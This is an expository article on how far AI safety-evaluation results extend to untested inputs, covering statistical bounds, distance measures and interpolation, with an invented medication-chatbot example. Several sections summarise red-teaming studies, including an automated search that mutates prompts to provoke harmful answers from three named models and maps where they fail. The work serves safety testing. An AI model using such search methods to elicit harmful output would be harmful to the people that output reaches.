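# Extrapolating AI Evaluation Results Beyond the Inputs That Were Tested

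## What a test result says about inputs nobody tested

To evaluate an AI system, evaluators run it on hundreds or thousands of questions, requests or tasks and count how often it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice. Developers and regulators treat the count as evidence about the released system, but people who use that system send it inputs that no evaluator tried. Extrapolation means estimating how the system behaves on inputs that the test covered barely or not at all.

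Evaluators cannot avoid extrapolating by testing every input. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that real conditions probably vary too much for exhaustive tests, and that users often find prompts that make language models behave in unintended ways. According to Chan, a reliable forecast requires knowing both the range of conditions the system will meet and how its behaviour under them will differ from its behaviour in the test.

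Draelos and colleagues ran a physician-led red-teaming exercise (a test in which people try to provoke failures) and assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 patient questions. They classed between 5% and 13% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that those figures do not estimate how often the chatbots give unsafe advice in routine use.

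### Tested inputs and target inputs

The *tested distribution* is the population of inputs from which the evaluators drew their test items. The *target distribution* is the population of inputs the system will receive in the use that a claim is about. A distribution includes how often inputs occur as well as which ones occur, so "mostly short English questions, with a few long conversations" roughly describes one. A distribution's *support* is the set of inputs it can produce. Evaluators would never draw an input from outside the tested distribution's support, however many test items they drew.

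The *failure rate* is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the system shows the behavior the evaluation looks for. "The model fails 1% of the time" is incomplete without the inputs and the unit of counting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card (the developer's published summary of its tests) for Anthropic's language model Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful from the published count, and that share is closer to what users encounter.

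Suppose a developer has built a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses and interactions. The developer expects four groups of inputs and has tested the chatbot for unsafe answers on three of them, scoring one answer per item.

| Group (invented data) | Share of expected use | Items tested | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: single questions in English | 60% | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.30 points |
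| B: single questions in Spanish | 20% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.20 points |
| C: long conversations in English | 15% | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.45 points |
| D: long conversations in Yoruba | 5% | 0 | none observed | unknown | 0 to 5 points |

Even leaving D aside, the test and the expected use differ in their mix of inputs. Single English questions make up 74% of the test items and 60% of the use, while long English conversations make up 7% of the items and 15% of the use. If only this mix changes and the system's behaviour on each input stays the same, statisticians call the change *covariate shift*. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) defines it as a change in P(x) but not in P(y | x), where x is an input and y is the outcome.

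For the tested groups, A, B and C, the developer can correct the failure rate without new tests by using each group's share of expected use. The raw count of 21 failures in 2,700 items gives a rate of 0.78%. Weighting each group's rate by its share gives a total of 0.95 percentage points. Since the three groups make up 95% of use, their combined failure rate is 1.0%. But the definition of covariate shift does not require the tested and expected inputs to overlap. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. This is covariate shift because a cartoon cat is still a cat, but reweighting the photographs can't correct for it because none of them are cartoons. The developer of the medication assistant has the same problem with group D.

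A system's behaviour can also change on the *same* input. If the developer replaces the underlying model after the test, or rewrites its standing instructions, an English question that got a safe answer in the test may now get an unsafe one, even if the mix of questions is unchanged. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) lists this as concept shift, in which P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same. Reweighting cannot correct for it, because the rates in the weighted sum are out of date.

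A real drop in performance can have several of these causes at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method for splitting a drop into three parts: more inputs of a hard but familiar kind, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent before. An unexpected surge of long English conversations would fall under the first part, and the Yoruba conversations under the third. The method requires that someone has already measured the drop on the new inputs, so it is more useful for explaining a drop than for predicting one.

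### Too few items, or the wrong ones

*Sampling error* comes from having too few items, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Another draw of 200 long English conversations might have produced three failures, or ten. *Extrapolation error* comes from having items that differ from the target inputs in some way that affects the outcome, and adding more items of the same kind does not reduce it.

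In the example, the tested groups contribute 0.95 points, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about ±0.44 points if the items are independent. Testing ten times as many items in each of the three groups, 27,000 in all, would cut the margin to about ±0.14 points. Group D, which was not tested, could still add anywhere from 0 to 5 points.

Much of evaluation statistics deals with sampling error. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. These intervals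 extend a result to untested questions, but only to *similar* ones. They don't account for a long conversation in a language the benchmark lacks.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), inferring expected error from test error can depend on the test items being a random sample from an underlying population, and may require a much larger sample once developers have adapted a model in response to its test results. Claims about a whole task, rather than a benchmark for it, require more than statistical estimation.

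Vaccination surveys show unusually clearly how much error an unrepresentative sample can cause, because their estimates can be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares two American surveys with counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One, run with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, from the Census Bureau, had about 75,000. Both overstated first-dose uptake, and the larger one was further off. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a more extreme result from India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses estimated uptake about as accurately as a simple random sample of 2 people would have. A designed survey of about 2,700 was about as accurate as a simple random sample of 9. An AI test that omits a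 group entirely is arguably in a worse position than these surveys, which presumably reached at least some of the people they under-counted.

Medical chatbots have also been tested on questions that differ in form from what users type. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when the researchers tested them alone. But people who used those models identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources, partly because they gave the models incomplete information. A larger set of complete, well-formed questions would not have revealed this problem.

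### The range that needs no assumption about group D

The developer can still say something about the overall rate without knowing anything about Yoruba conversations. The overall failure rate R is the sum of each group's rate times its share of use:

R = 0.60 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 1.0% + 0.15 × 3.0% + 0.05 × r = 0.95% + 0.05 × r

Here r is the unknown failure rate in group D. Since r must be between 0% and 100%, R lies between 0.95% and 5.95%, ignoring sampling error.

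The economist Charles Manski worked out the general bounds for surveys with missing answers. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows that the probability of an event is at least its rate among observed cases times the share observed, and at most that product plus the share unobserved. The range is therefore always as wide as the unobserved share, here five points, however large the survey. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, makes the same point about experiments, where a trial on a known fraction of a population still bounds the result for the whole population.

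The range requires no assumptions about D, but it does require that the tested items in A, B and C are fair samples of what those users will ask, that the assistant has not changed since the test, and that the shares are right. If Yoruba conversations turn out to be 10% of use, the range becomes twice as wide. Mukundan and colleagues make this point about open-ended conversation, where the next input depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer and the interface design. An evaluator can always write down a distribution over such inputs, but future conversations may not follow it.

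A range of 0.95% to 5.95% may be too wide to act on. Narrowing it requires either testing group D or assuming something about it, and every method of extrapolation relies on such an assumption.

| Assumption about group D | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95% to 5.95% |
| It fails at most 20% of the time | 0.95% to 1.95% |
| It fails at least as often as C, and at most 20% of the time | 1.10% to 1.95% |
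| It fails exactly as often as C | 1.10% |
| It fails as often as the tested groups do on average | 1.00% |

Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. Nearest-neighbour filling gives an untested input the result of the most similar tested input, so it would produce the 1.10% if C is the group most similar to D. A developer who publishes only the tested average and lets readers apply it to all users has made the last row's assumption without stating it. That assumption is a version of what statisticians call "missing at random". Manski notes that the data in hand cannot refute it, and in this example no result from groups A, B and C could contradict a claim about D.

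A close fit to the tested inputs doesn't justify confidence beyond them. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted several kinds of model to data from a cubic curve, with inputs between −2 and 2, and then looked at the predictions outside that interval. The linear model continued in a straight line, the tree-based model stayed flat, and the neural network, which had matched the data almost perfectly, gave arbitrary predictions. Their own method does extrapolate successfully in some settings, but only under stated assumptions. For example, the true curve must only rise or only fall, and the random noise must enter in a particular way.

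### When the test finds no failures

Developers often report that a test found no failures at all. This does not put the failure rate at zero. If the true rate is p and the n items are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

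The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small drug trials, for any confidence level, in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. In their example, seven patients who all keep their hearing are enough to exclude a 31% rate of hearing loss at 90% confidence. For AI tests, Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 prompts exclude failure rates above 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 exclude rates above 0.14%.

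Independence is hard to satisfy because evaluators often write many variants of one prompt. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants of each prompt and ρ is the correlation among their outcomes. With ten variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 2,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly for a formal interval.

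The limit also applies only to the distribution that the evaluators sampled. If all 2,700 items in the example had passed, the developer could exclude failure rates above 0.11% for the tested mix of inputs. But the overall failure rate in use could still be 5% if the assistant failed in every Yoruba conversation. Kaur argues more generally that a system could pass every test item and still fail almost 100% of the time in deployment, if all its failures lie among inputs that the test almost never samples and users almost always send. To rule this out, the evaluator has to defend an assumption that links the tested inputs to those in deployment.

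Sampling the missing group is far more efficient than adding samples from the others. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety practice applies the rule of three within subgroups such as age bands. If the developer drew 300 representative Yoruba conversations and found no failures, it could exclude failure rates above 1% in group D at 95% confidence. The group's largest possible contribution to the overall failure rate would fall from 5 percentage points to 0.05.

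### Average, group and worst input

How much the missing group matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. It matters least for a claim about the average rate across all use. "Fewer than 7% of answers are unsafe" holds whatever the unsafe rate in D is, even with a margin for sampling error, because D is a small part of use.

The same reasoning does not support a claim that the assistant is safe enough in *each* group. For C, with 6 failures in 200, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to about 6%, so there is considerable uncertainty even in a group that was tested. For D, which was not tested, the interval is 0 to 100%. A patient who writes in Yoruba cannot use the overall figure to judge the advice they will get.

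The hardest claim to support is one about the worst input, for example that no question will lead the assistant to recommend a lethal dose. Random sampling cannot establish this even within group A, since a clean run of 3,000 questions is consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, or a thousand unsafe answers in a million. Kaur observes that one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that a system is capable of it, while a clean run of any length is almost no evidence that it is incapable. Extrapolation weakens this kind of claim the most because a single bad input refutes it, whereas an estimate of the average can be wrong about many individual inputs and still be close. People trying to make a system fail can also look for that input far from anything the evaluators tried.

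## Choosing how to measure distance between inputs

Nearest-neighbour filling assigned group C's 3% failure rate to group D, the untested Yoruba conversations, because both groups consist of long conversations. But the developer could argue that D is most like group B, the Spanish questions, because users in both groups write in a language other than English. The estimate for D would then drop to 1%, although the assistant has not changed.

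To measure how far an input is from the tested inputs, an evaluator has to choose a *space*, which describes every input with the same kinds of numbers or labels, and a *metric*, which turns two descriptions into a distance. For text, a common distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers). This distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Evaluators can choose from four main kinds of space.

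| Space | Two inputs are close when | What it tends to miss | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | they are about the same topic | negation, quantities, difficulty | an embedding model |
| The model's internal representations | the model processes them alike | an explanation of why they are close | access to the model's internals |
| Hand-defined attributes | they share a language, length or set of tools | anything nobody listed | a label for each attribute |
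| Rated task demands | they require similar abilities at similar levels | failures that do not come from lack of ability | rubrics and a rater |

### Text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Measuring distance this way takes little compute and requires no access to the system under test.

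Much of the evidence on what these distances capture comes from research on *routing*, choosing which of several language models should answer a prompt. A router estimates how each model would do on a new prompt from its results on old ones, so it faces the same problem as an evaluator. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 35,000 prompts from RouterBench, a collection of seven benchmarks. On average, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark, compared with about 30% of randomly chosen prompts. Predicting from neighbours works well enough when new prompts resemble old ones. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that a prompt's neighbours predict which models will answer it correctly about as well as trained routers do.

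The neighbours were much less useful when Torti and colleagues withheld a whole benchmark. Most of the neighbours of its prompts then came from a single other benchmark. The researchers repeated the comparison for each of the seven benchmarks at 13 settings of how heavily cost should count, and the benchmark that supplied the most neighbours was the best guide to the models' relative performance in only 7 of the 91 cases. Picking one of the six remaining benchmarks at random would have found the best guide in about 15, though the 13 settings are far from independent. Routing by neighbours scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines accuracy and cost, while always using the best single model scored 0.6618.

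Embeddings can also miss small changes in wording that reverse the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two nearly identical sentences about grant funding had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the usual definition of textual similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people also tend to reverse a statement by inserting or swapping a word and keeping the rest. In its data, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.06 for faithful restatements.

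Numbers are a particular concern for the medication assistant. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. If the same holds for doses, a question about 5 mg and a question about 50 mg could have similar embeddings even though only one dose is safe.

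One remedy is to add information about failures to the text before embedding it. *ProbeLLM* (2026) combines each failed question with a description of the error, so that failures with a similar cause end up close together. This helps evaluators sort failures they have already found, but an untested input has no error description to add.

### The model's internal representations

A language model turns each input into successive layers of numbers, called hidden states, before producing an answer. If the model processes two inputs alike, their hidden states should be similar, so distances between hidden states might match differences in the model's behaviour more closely than distances between topics do.

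Torti and colleagues tested a version of this idea by replacing the text embeddings with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, while keeping the routing rules the same. On withheld benchmarks, the score for routing by neighbours rose from 0.6615 to 0.7007 in RouterBench and from 0.7529 to 0.7731 in a second collection, SPROUT. The new neighbours nearly always had the same answer format as the prompt, either multiple-choice or free-form. When the researchers used text embeddings again but allowed only neighbours with the same format, they recovered about 90% of the gain in RouterBench but only about a quarter in SPROUT.

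These results are weaker evidence for safety testing than they first appear. On RouterBench, most of the gain came from better estimates of what each answer would cost. When cost did not count, no router beat the best single model on withheld benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also not among the models whose results the researchers were predicting, so the experiment does not show how well an evaluated model's own hidden states would work. Outside evaluators often can't use those hidden states because many developers don't give them access.

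### Hand-defined attributes

An evaluator can instead describe each input by attributes such as its language, its length and the tools available to the system. People can read and dispute these descriptions, which is hard to do with a list of 768 numbers. There is also evidence that failures are concentrated in inputs with particular attributes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes tests built from templates with adjustable values, in which a small subset of the values accounted for a large share of the failures.

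The evaluator still has to decide how much each difference counts. If distance is the number of attributes on which two groups differ, and the attributes are language and length, then D is one step from C and two steps from A and B. If the evaluator records language only as English or not English, D is one step from both B and C, so this measure doesn't settle the dispute at the start of this section.

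Differences in unlisted attributes don't affect the distance. Suppose the assistant gives unsafe answers about medicines with brand names used only in Nigeria. If the distance is based only on language and length, it is zero between a question that includes such a name and one of the same language and length that doesn't.

### Rated task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks by what they require of whoever attempts them. It provides rubrics for 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. For example, a puzzle about another person's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative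 reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

Two questions on unrelated topics can be close in this space if they are hard in the same ways. This seems to help with unfamiliar material, since predictors that used the ratings did better on new tasks than predictors that used embeddings. However, a plain distance ignores whether a question is harder or easier than the tested ones. A question one level harder than anything in the test is as far away as one that is one level easier, but the harder one is more worrying.

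The ratings cover the ability a task requires, but systems also fail for other reasons. An assistant might be able to work out the safe dose and still recommend an unsafe one because the user keeps insisting. Translating an English conversation into Yoruba would presumably leave most of its ratings unchanged, so the space could put D right next to C even if the assistant is much worse in Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for traits that affect safety.

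### Why distance weakens in many dimensions

Each dimension added to the description of an input makes it harder to find tested points close to a new one. This is a drawback of combining everything into one long description to avoid the choice.

Suppose test inputs are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, and the evaluator wants a smaller cube around a new input that contains 1% of them. In d dimensions, a cube with edge e has volume eᵈ, so the edge has to be

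e = 0.01^(1/d)

In two dimensions the edge is 0.1, so the neighbours differ from the new input by a small part of each attribute's range. In 10 dimensions it is about 0.63, so the neighbourhood spans nearly two-thirds of every attribute's range. In 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, it is 0.994.

Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The standard deviation of the distance between two random points in the cube is about 19% of the average distance in 10 dimensions, but only about 2% in 768. With so many dimensions, an input's nearest tested point is hardly nearer than the others.

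Real inputs do not fill the whole space, which partly solves the problem. A mountain road winds through three-dimensional space, but a single number, the distance along the road, locates a car on it. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 2 to 28 for 768-dimensional embeddings of RouterBench prompts.

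Li used TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d). This median is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.025 in 28, so TwoNN can estimate d from the observed ratios.

Li shows that the number of tested points needed for routing by neighbours grows in proportion to 1/δᵈ, where δ is the distance within which results stay similar and d is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. Halving δ multiplies the number of points needed by 4 when d is 2, and by about 268 million when d is 28. An estimate of intrinsic dimension also describes only the inputs used to compute it. Even if English and Spanish questions lie close to a simple surface, Yoruba conversations may not lie on the same one.

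### Checking whether target inputs differ from tested ones

Once evaluators have chosen a space, they can check whether the target inputs occupy the same part of it as the tested ones. The *classifier two-sample test* does this without running the system on the target inputs:

1. Collect equal numbers of tested inputs and target inputs, and describe all of them in the chosen space.
2. Train a classifier on part of the data to tell which set an input came from.
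3. Score the inputs that the classifier did not see in training, and compute the AUC. This is the probability that a random target input gets a higher "target" score than a random tested input.
4. Split the tested inputs in half at random and repeat the procedure on the two halves, to see what AUC chance alone produces.

An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and 1.0 means it separated them perfectly. Two-sample tests start from the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution (*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, 2016), and an AUC clearly above 0.5 is evidence against it. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that testing with a classifier is poorly suited to small data sets, because some of the data must be used to train the classifier.

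*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studies how to train language models to refuse harmful requests. It uses this test to support its claim that its three test benchmarks differ from the training prompts. The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data. A second embedding model gave similar figures.

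A high AUC shows that inputs differ, but it doesn't show that the system will behave differently on them. AdvBench was the easiest benchmark to tell apart from the training data, yet after standard safety training, two of the three models gave harmful answers least often on AdvBench, while the third did so most often there. The type of harm was more informative. After standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of benchmark prompts for types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% for better-represented types.

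A low AUC can be misleading too. If the embedding ignores doses, the classifier can't detect that target users ask about doses ten times larger. A low AUC can also hide differences in a small group. Suppose the developer of the medication assistant compares the test items with a sample of all expected use, and the two match except for D. D is only 5% of use, so even if the classifier recognises every Yoruba conversation, the AUC is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the AUC for the two halves of the training data had a standard deviation of 0.014, so 0.525 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. The developer should run the test on each group separately.

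### Checking whether distance predicts behaviour

The *variogram* addresses whether distance in the chosen space has anything to do with behaviour. It comes from mining, where engineers use it to estimate the ore between drill holes. For an AI test the steps are:

1. For every pair of tested inputs, compute the distance between them and the squared difference between their results.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by distance.
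3. Average the squared differences in each bin and plot the averages against distance. By convention, statisticians halve the averages.

If nearby inputs produce similar results, the curve starts low and rises. The distance at which it levels off suggests a length scale, beyond which a tested result is little help in predicting the result for a new input. Gaussian processes, a method for predicting results at untested points, use a length scale of this kind. If the curve starts well above zero, even very similar inputs get different results, perhaps because the system's answers vary at random. If the curve is flat, distance in this space doesn't help predict behaviour, and the evaluator needs a different space.

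When results are pass or fail, the squared difference is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs failed and 0 otherwise. Group C has 6 failures among 200 items, which makes 19,900 pairs. Of these, 1,164 (5.8%) combine a failure with a pass. If distance were unrelated to the results, the average squared difference in every bin would be roughly 5.8% before halving. But only 15 pairs consist of two failures, so the chance positions of the six failed conversations could create a slope or hide one. Graded scores for how unsafe each answer is would give the developer more information.

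Li ran a similar check, measuring how strongly models' scores on one question correlated with their scores on another, then grouping the question pairs by embedding distance. Agreement between scores fell as distance grew, and the correlation between agreement and distance was −0.815 on a set of science questions and −0.875 on a set of mathematics problems. These figures describe averages over many pairs, so they overstate how closely agreement tracks distance for individual pairs.

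Torti and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for difficulty, measured as the share of models that answered a question successfully. They compared questions only within the same benchmark and, where labels existed, the same subject. A question's ten nearest neighbours were only 4% closer to it in difficulty than randomly chosen questions on RouterBench, and 25% closer on SPROUT. A variogram that pools all topics could therefore slope upwards just because some topics are harder than others, even if the variogram within each topic is almost flat. Evaluators should plot both the pooled and the within-topic variograms. Neither can show whether the relationship continues beyond the tested inputs, because both use only pairs of tested inputs.

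### A map of harmful behaviour

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped how three language models respond to harmful requests, using two hand-defined attributes of the prompt: how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. A language model rated every prompt on both attributes, and the researchers divided the space of ratings into a 25 by 25 grid.

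A search program filled the grid, starting from 100 prompts. In each of 15,000 rounds, it altered a prompt it had already found, sent the new prompt to the model under test and placed that prompt in the cell that matched its ratings. Two other language models judged the harmfulness of each answer in ten categories, and the highest category score, between 0 and 1, became the prompt's score. Each cell kept only its highest-scoring prompt.

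| Model | Share of cells filled | Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.04% | 93.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.32% | 64.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.32% | 0% | 0.47 |

Scores on Llama-3-8B's map are high and nearly even, with a few narrow dips, so a filled cell's score is usually a good estimate for the cell beside it. On GPT-OSS-20B's map, harmful and safe cells are mixed together, and a small change in either attribute can move the score from one extreme towards the other. An evaluator who gave an empty cell on this map its neighbour's score would often be badly wrong. Both maps use the same attributes and grid, so a length scale estimated for one model may not hold for another.

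The maps also show how a flat variogram could be misread. For Llama-3-8B, the curve would probably be nearly flat and close to zero because the scores hardly vary. Distance would carry little information, but extrapolating within the mapped region would still be fairly safe.

Two attributes leave out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. Prompts in neighbouring cells may ask for different kinds of harm, which could explain some of the breaks in GPT-OSS-20B's map. The scores also depend on the two judge models, which Munshi and colleagues say people should check for bias.

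The search also looked for failures, so the share of cells above 0.5 is not a failure rate. With the same number of queries, another attack method, PAIR, filled 63.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's cells, and only 18.5% of those scored above 0.5. Many of the cells that the main search left empty were therefore reachable, and the proportion of harmful cells depended heavily on the search method. All the prompts were single messages, so the maps don't cover long conversations like those in groups C and D.

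## Filling in untested points from tested neighbours

Once evaluators can compute distances between inputs, they can estimate the result at an untested point from the results at tested ones. Five standard methods do this, and they differ most in their estimates for points far from every tested point. In the formulas below, y₁ to yₙ are the results at n tested points, and dᵢ is the distance from the new point to the i-th tested point. A result can be a pass or fail on a single input, or the failure rate for a group of similar inputs.

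All five methods assume that inputs close together give similar results. Engineers who map mobile-phone coverage make the same assumption when they estimate signal strength between the places they measured. Qureshi, Masood and colleagues (2023) survey such methods in *Towards Addressing Training Data Scarcity Challenge in Emerging Radio Access Networks* and recommend them when the measurements are few but representative. If the measurements are unrepresentative, they advise collecting real data or generating synthetic data instead. The medication assistant's 2,700 test items are unrepresentative because none of them are Yoruba conversations.

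To compare the methods, suppose an evaluator measures a 1% failure rate at a single point, with enough items that sampling error is negligible.

### Averaging over neighbours

Nearest-neighbour filling, the simplest method, assumes that nothing relevant changes between a point and its nearest tested neighbour. In the example, it therefore gives 1% whether the new point is 0.5 or 500 units away.

Averaging the k nearest results makes the estimate less dependent on chance in any one of them:

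estimate = (y₁ + … + yₖ) / k, where y₁ to yₖ are the k nearest results

This assumes the failure rate is roughly constant across the neighbourhood. A larger k averages out more chance variation but includes points farther away, where the rate may differ.

*Inverse-distance weighting* uses more of the tested points and gives the closer ones more influence:

estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/dᵢᵖ

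The evaluator chooses the power p, often 2. Suppose a second measurement is 9%, and the new point is 1 unit from the 1% result and 3 units from the 9% result. With p = 2, the weights are 1 and 1/9, so the estimate is 1.8%. If the new point moves 100 units farther from both, the distances become 101 and 103, the weights are almost equal, and the estimate rises to 4.9%. Far from all the data, inverse-distance weighting therefore gives roughly the plain average of all the measurements.

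None of these formulas produces a warning when the nearest tested point is far away. An evaluator can report that distance alongside the estimate, but has to decide separately how much it should reduce confidence.

### Limiting how fast results can change

Another approach is to assume that the failure rate cannot change by more than L percentage points per unit of distance, which mathematicians call a *Lipschitz condition*. Each tested point then limits the rate at the new point, and the evaluator keeps the tightest limits:

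highest possible rate = the smallest value of yᵢ + L × dᵢ

lowest possible rate = the largest value of yᵢ − L × dᵢ

With L = 4 and the single measurement of 1%, the ceiling is 3% at distance 0.5, 5% at distance 1 and 9% at distance 2. The floor reaches 0% at distance 0.25. At a distance of about 25, the ceiling reaches 100%, so the bounds give no information. This method shows how much the evaluator doesn't know, but it doesn't give a best estimate within the range.

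L is hard to justify. If two tested points are one unit apart and their failure rates differ by 6 points, L must be at least 6. Test results can therefore show that a proposed L is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough, because the failure rate may change most steeply where nobody tested. On Munshi and colleagues' map of GPT-OSS-20B, harmful and safe cells were mixed together. For a system like that, a valid L might be so large that the bounds would be useless beyond the neighbouring cell.

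### Gaussian-process regression

Gaussian-process regression replaces the fixed limit with probabilities. It's also called *kriging*, a name that the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* traces to geostatistics. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. State a *prior*, the failure rate expected before any testing. The example uses a prior mean m of 5% and a prior standard deviation s of 2 points.
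2. Choose a *kernel*, a function that sets how strongly the results at two points are related, given the distance between them. The squared-exponential kernel gives a correlation of ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale.
3. Measure some points and update the prior. For a single noise-free measurement y at distance d, the formulas are:

estimate = m + ρ × (y − m)

standard deviation = s × √(1 − ρ²)

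With a length scale of 1, the correlation at distance 1 is 0.607. The estimate is 5 + 0.607 × (1 − 5) = 2.6%, and the standard deviation is 2 × √(1 − 0.368) = 1.6 percentage points.

With several tested points, the formulas use matrices:

estimate = m + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = s² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here k is the vector of covariances (s² times the correlation) between the new point and each tested point, K is the matrix of covariances among the tested points, y is the vector of results, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. Because the formula includes K, two noise-free measurements at almost the same point count for little more than one.

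*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (Moran and Morato, 2025) uses the noise-free version of these formulas to estimate how often an engineered system will fail, in cases where each simulation of the system takes a lot of computation. Evaluating language models usually requires the version with noise, because the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time.

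The table applies the methods to the single measurement of 1%. The Gaussian-process columns give the estimate and one standard deviation.

| Distance from the measurement | Neighbour methods | Lipschitz range, L = 4 | Gaussian process, length scale 1 | Gaussian process, length scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0% to 3% | 1.5% ± 0.9 | 1.1% ± 0.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 0% to 5% | 2.6% ± 1.6 | 1.5% ± 0.9 |
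| 2 | 1% | 0% to 9% | 4.5% ± 2.0 | 2.6% ± 1.6 |
| 25 | 1% | 0% to 100% | 5.0% ± 2.0 | 5.0% ± 2.0 |

Far from the measurement, the Gaussian process's prediction returns to the prior of 5% ± 2 points. Its standard deviation grows with distance but never exceeds the prior's, so even at distance 25 it assigns almost no probability to a failure rate as high as 20%.

### Choosing the length scale

Doubling the length scale has the same effect as halving every distance. At distance 2, the estimate drops from 4.5% to 2.6% and the standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.6 points, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about the system. Halving L similarly lowers the Lipschitz ceilings to 2%, 3% and 5% at the three shorter distances.

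Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, measure how much the data have contributed to a prediction. Their *knowledge score* is the fraction of the prior variance that the data have removed:

knowledge score = (prior variance − variance after testing) / prior variance

A score of 1 means the data have removed all the uncertainty, and a score near 0 means the prediction comes mostly from the prior. In the example the score is ρ², which falls from 0.78 at distance 0.5 to 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. But the knowledge score is only as trustworthy as the kernel, since doubling the length scale raises the score at distance 2 from 0.02 to 0.37.

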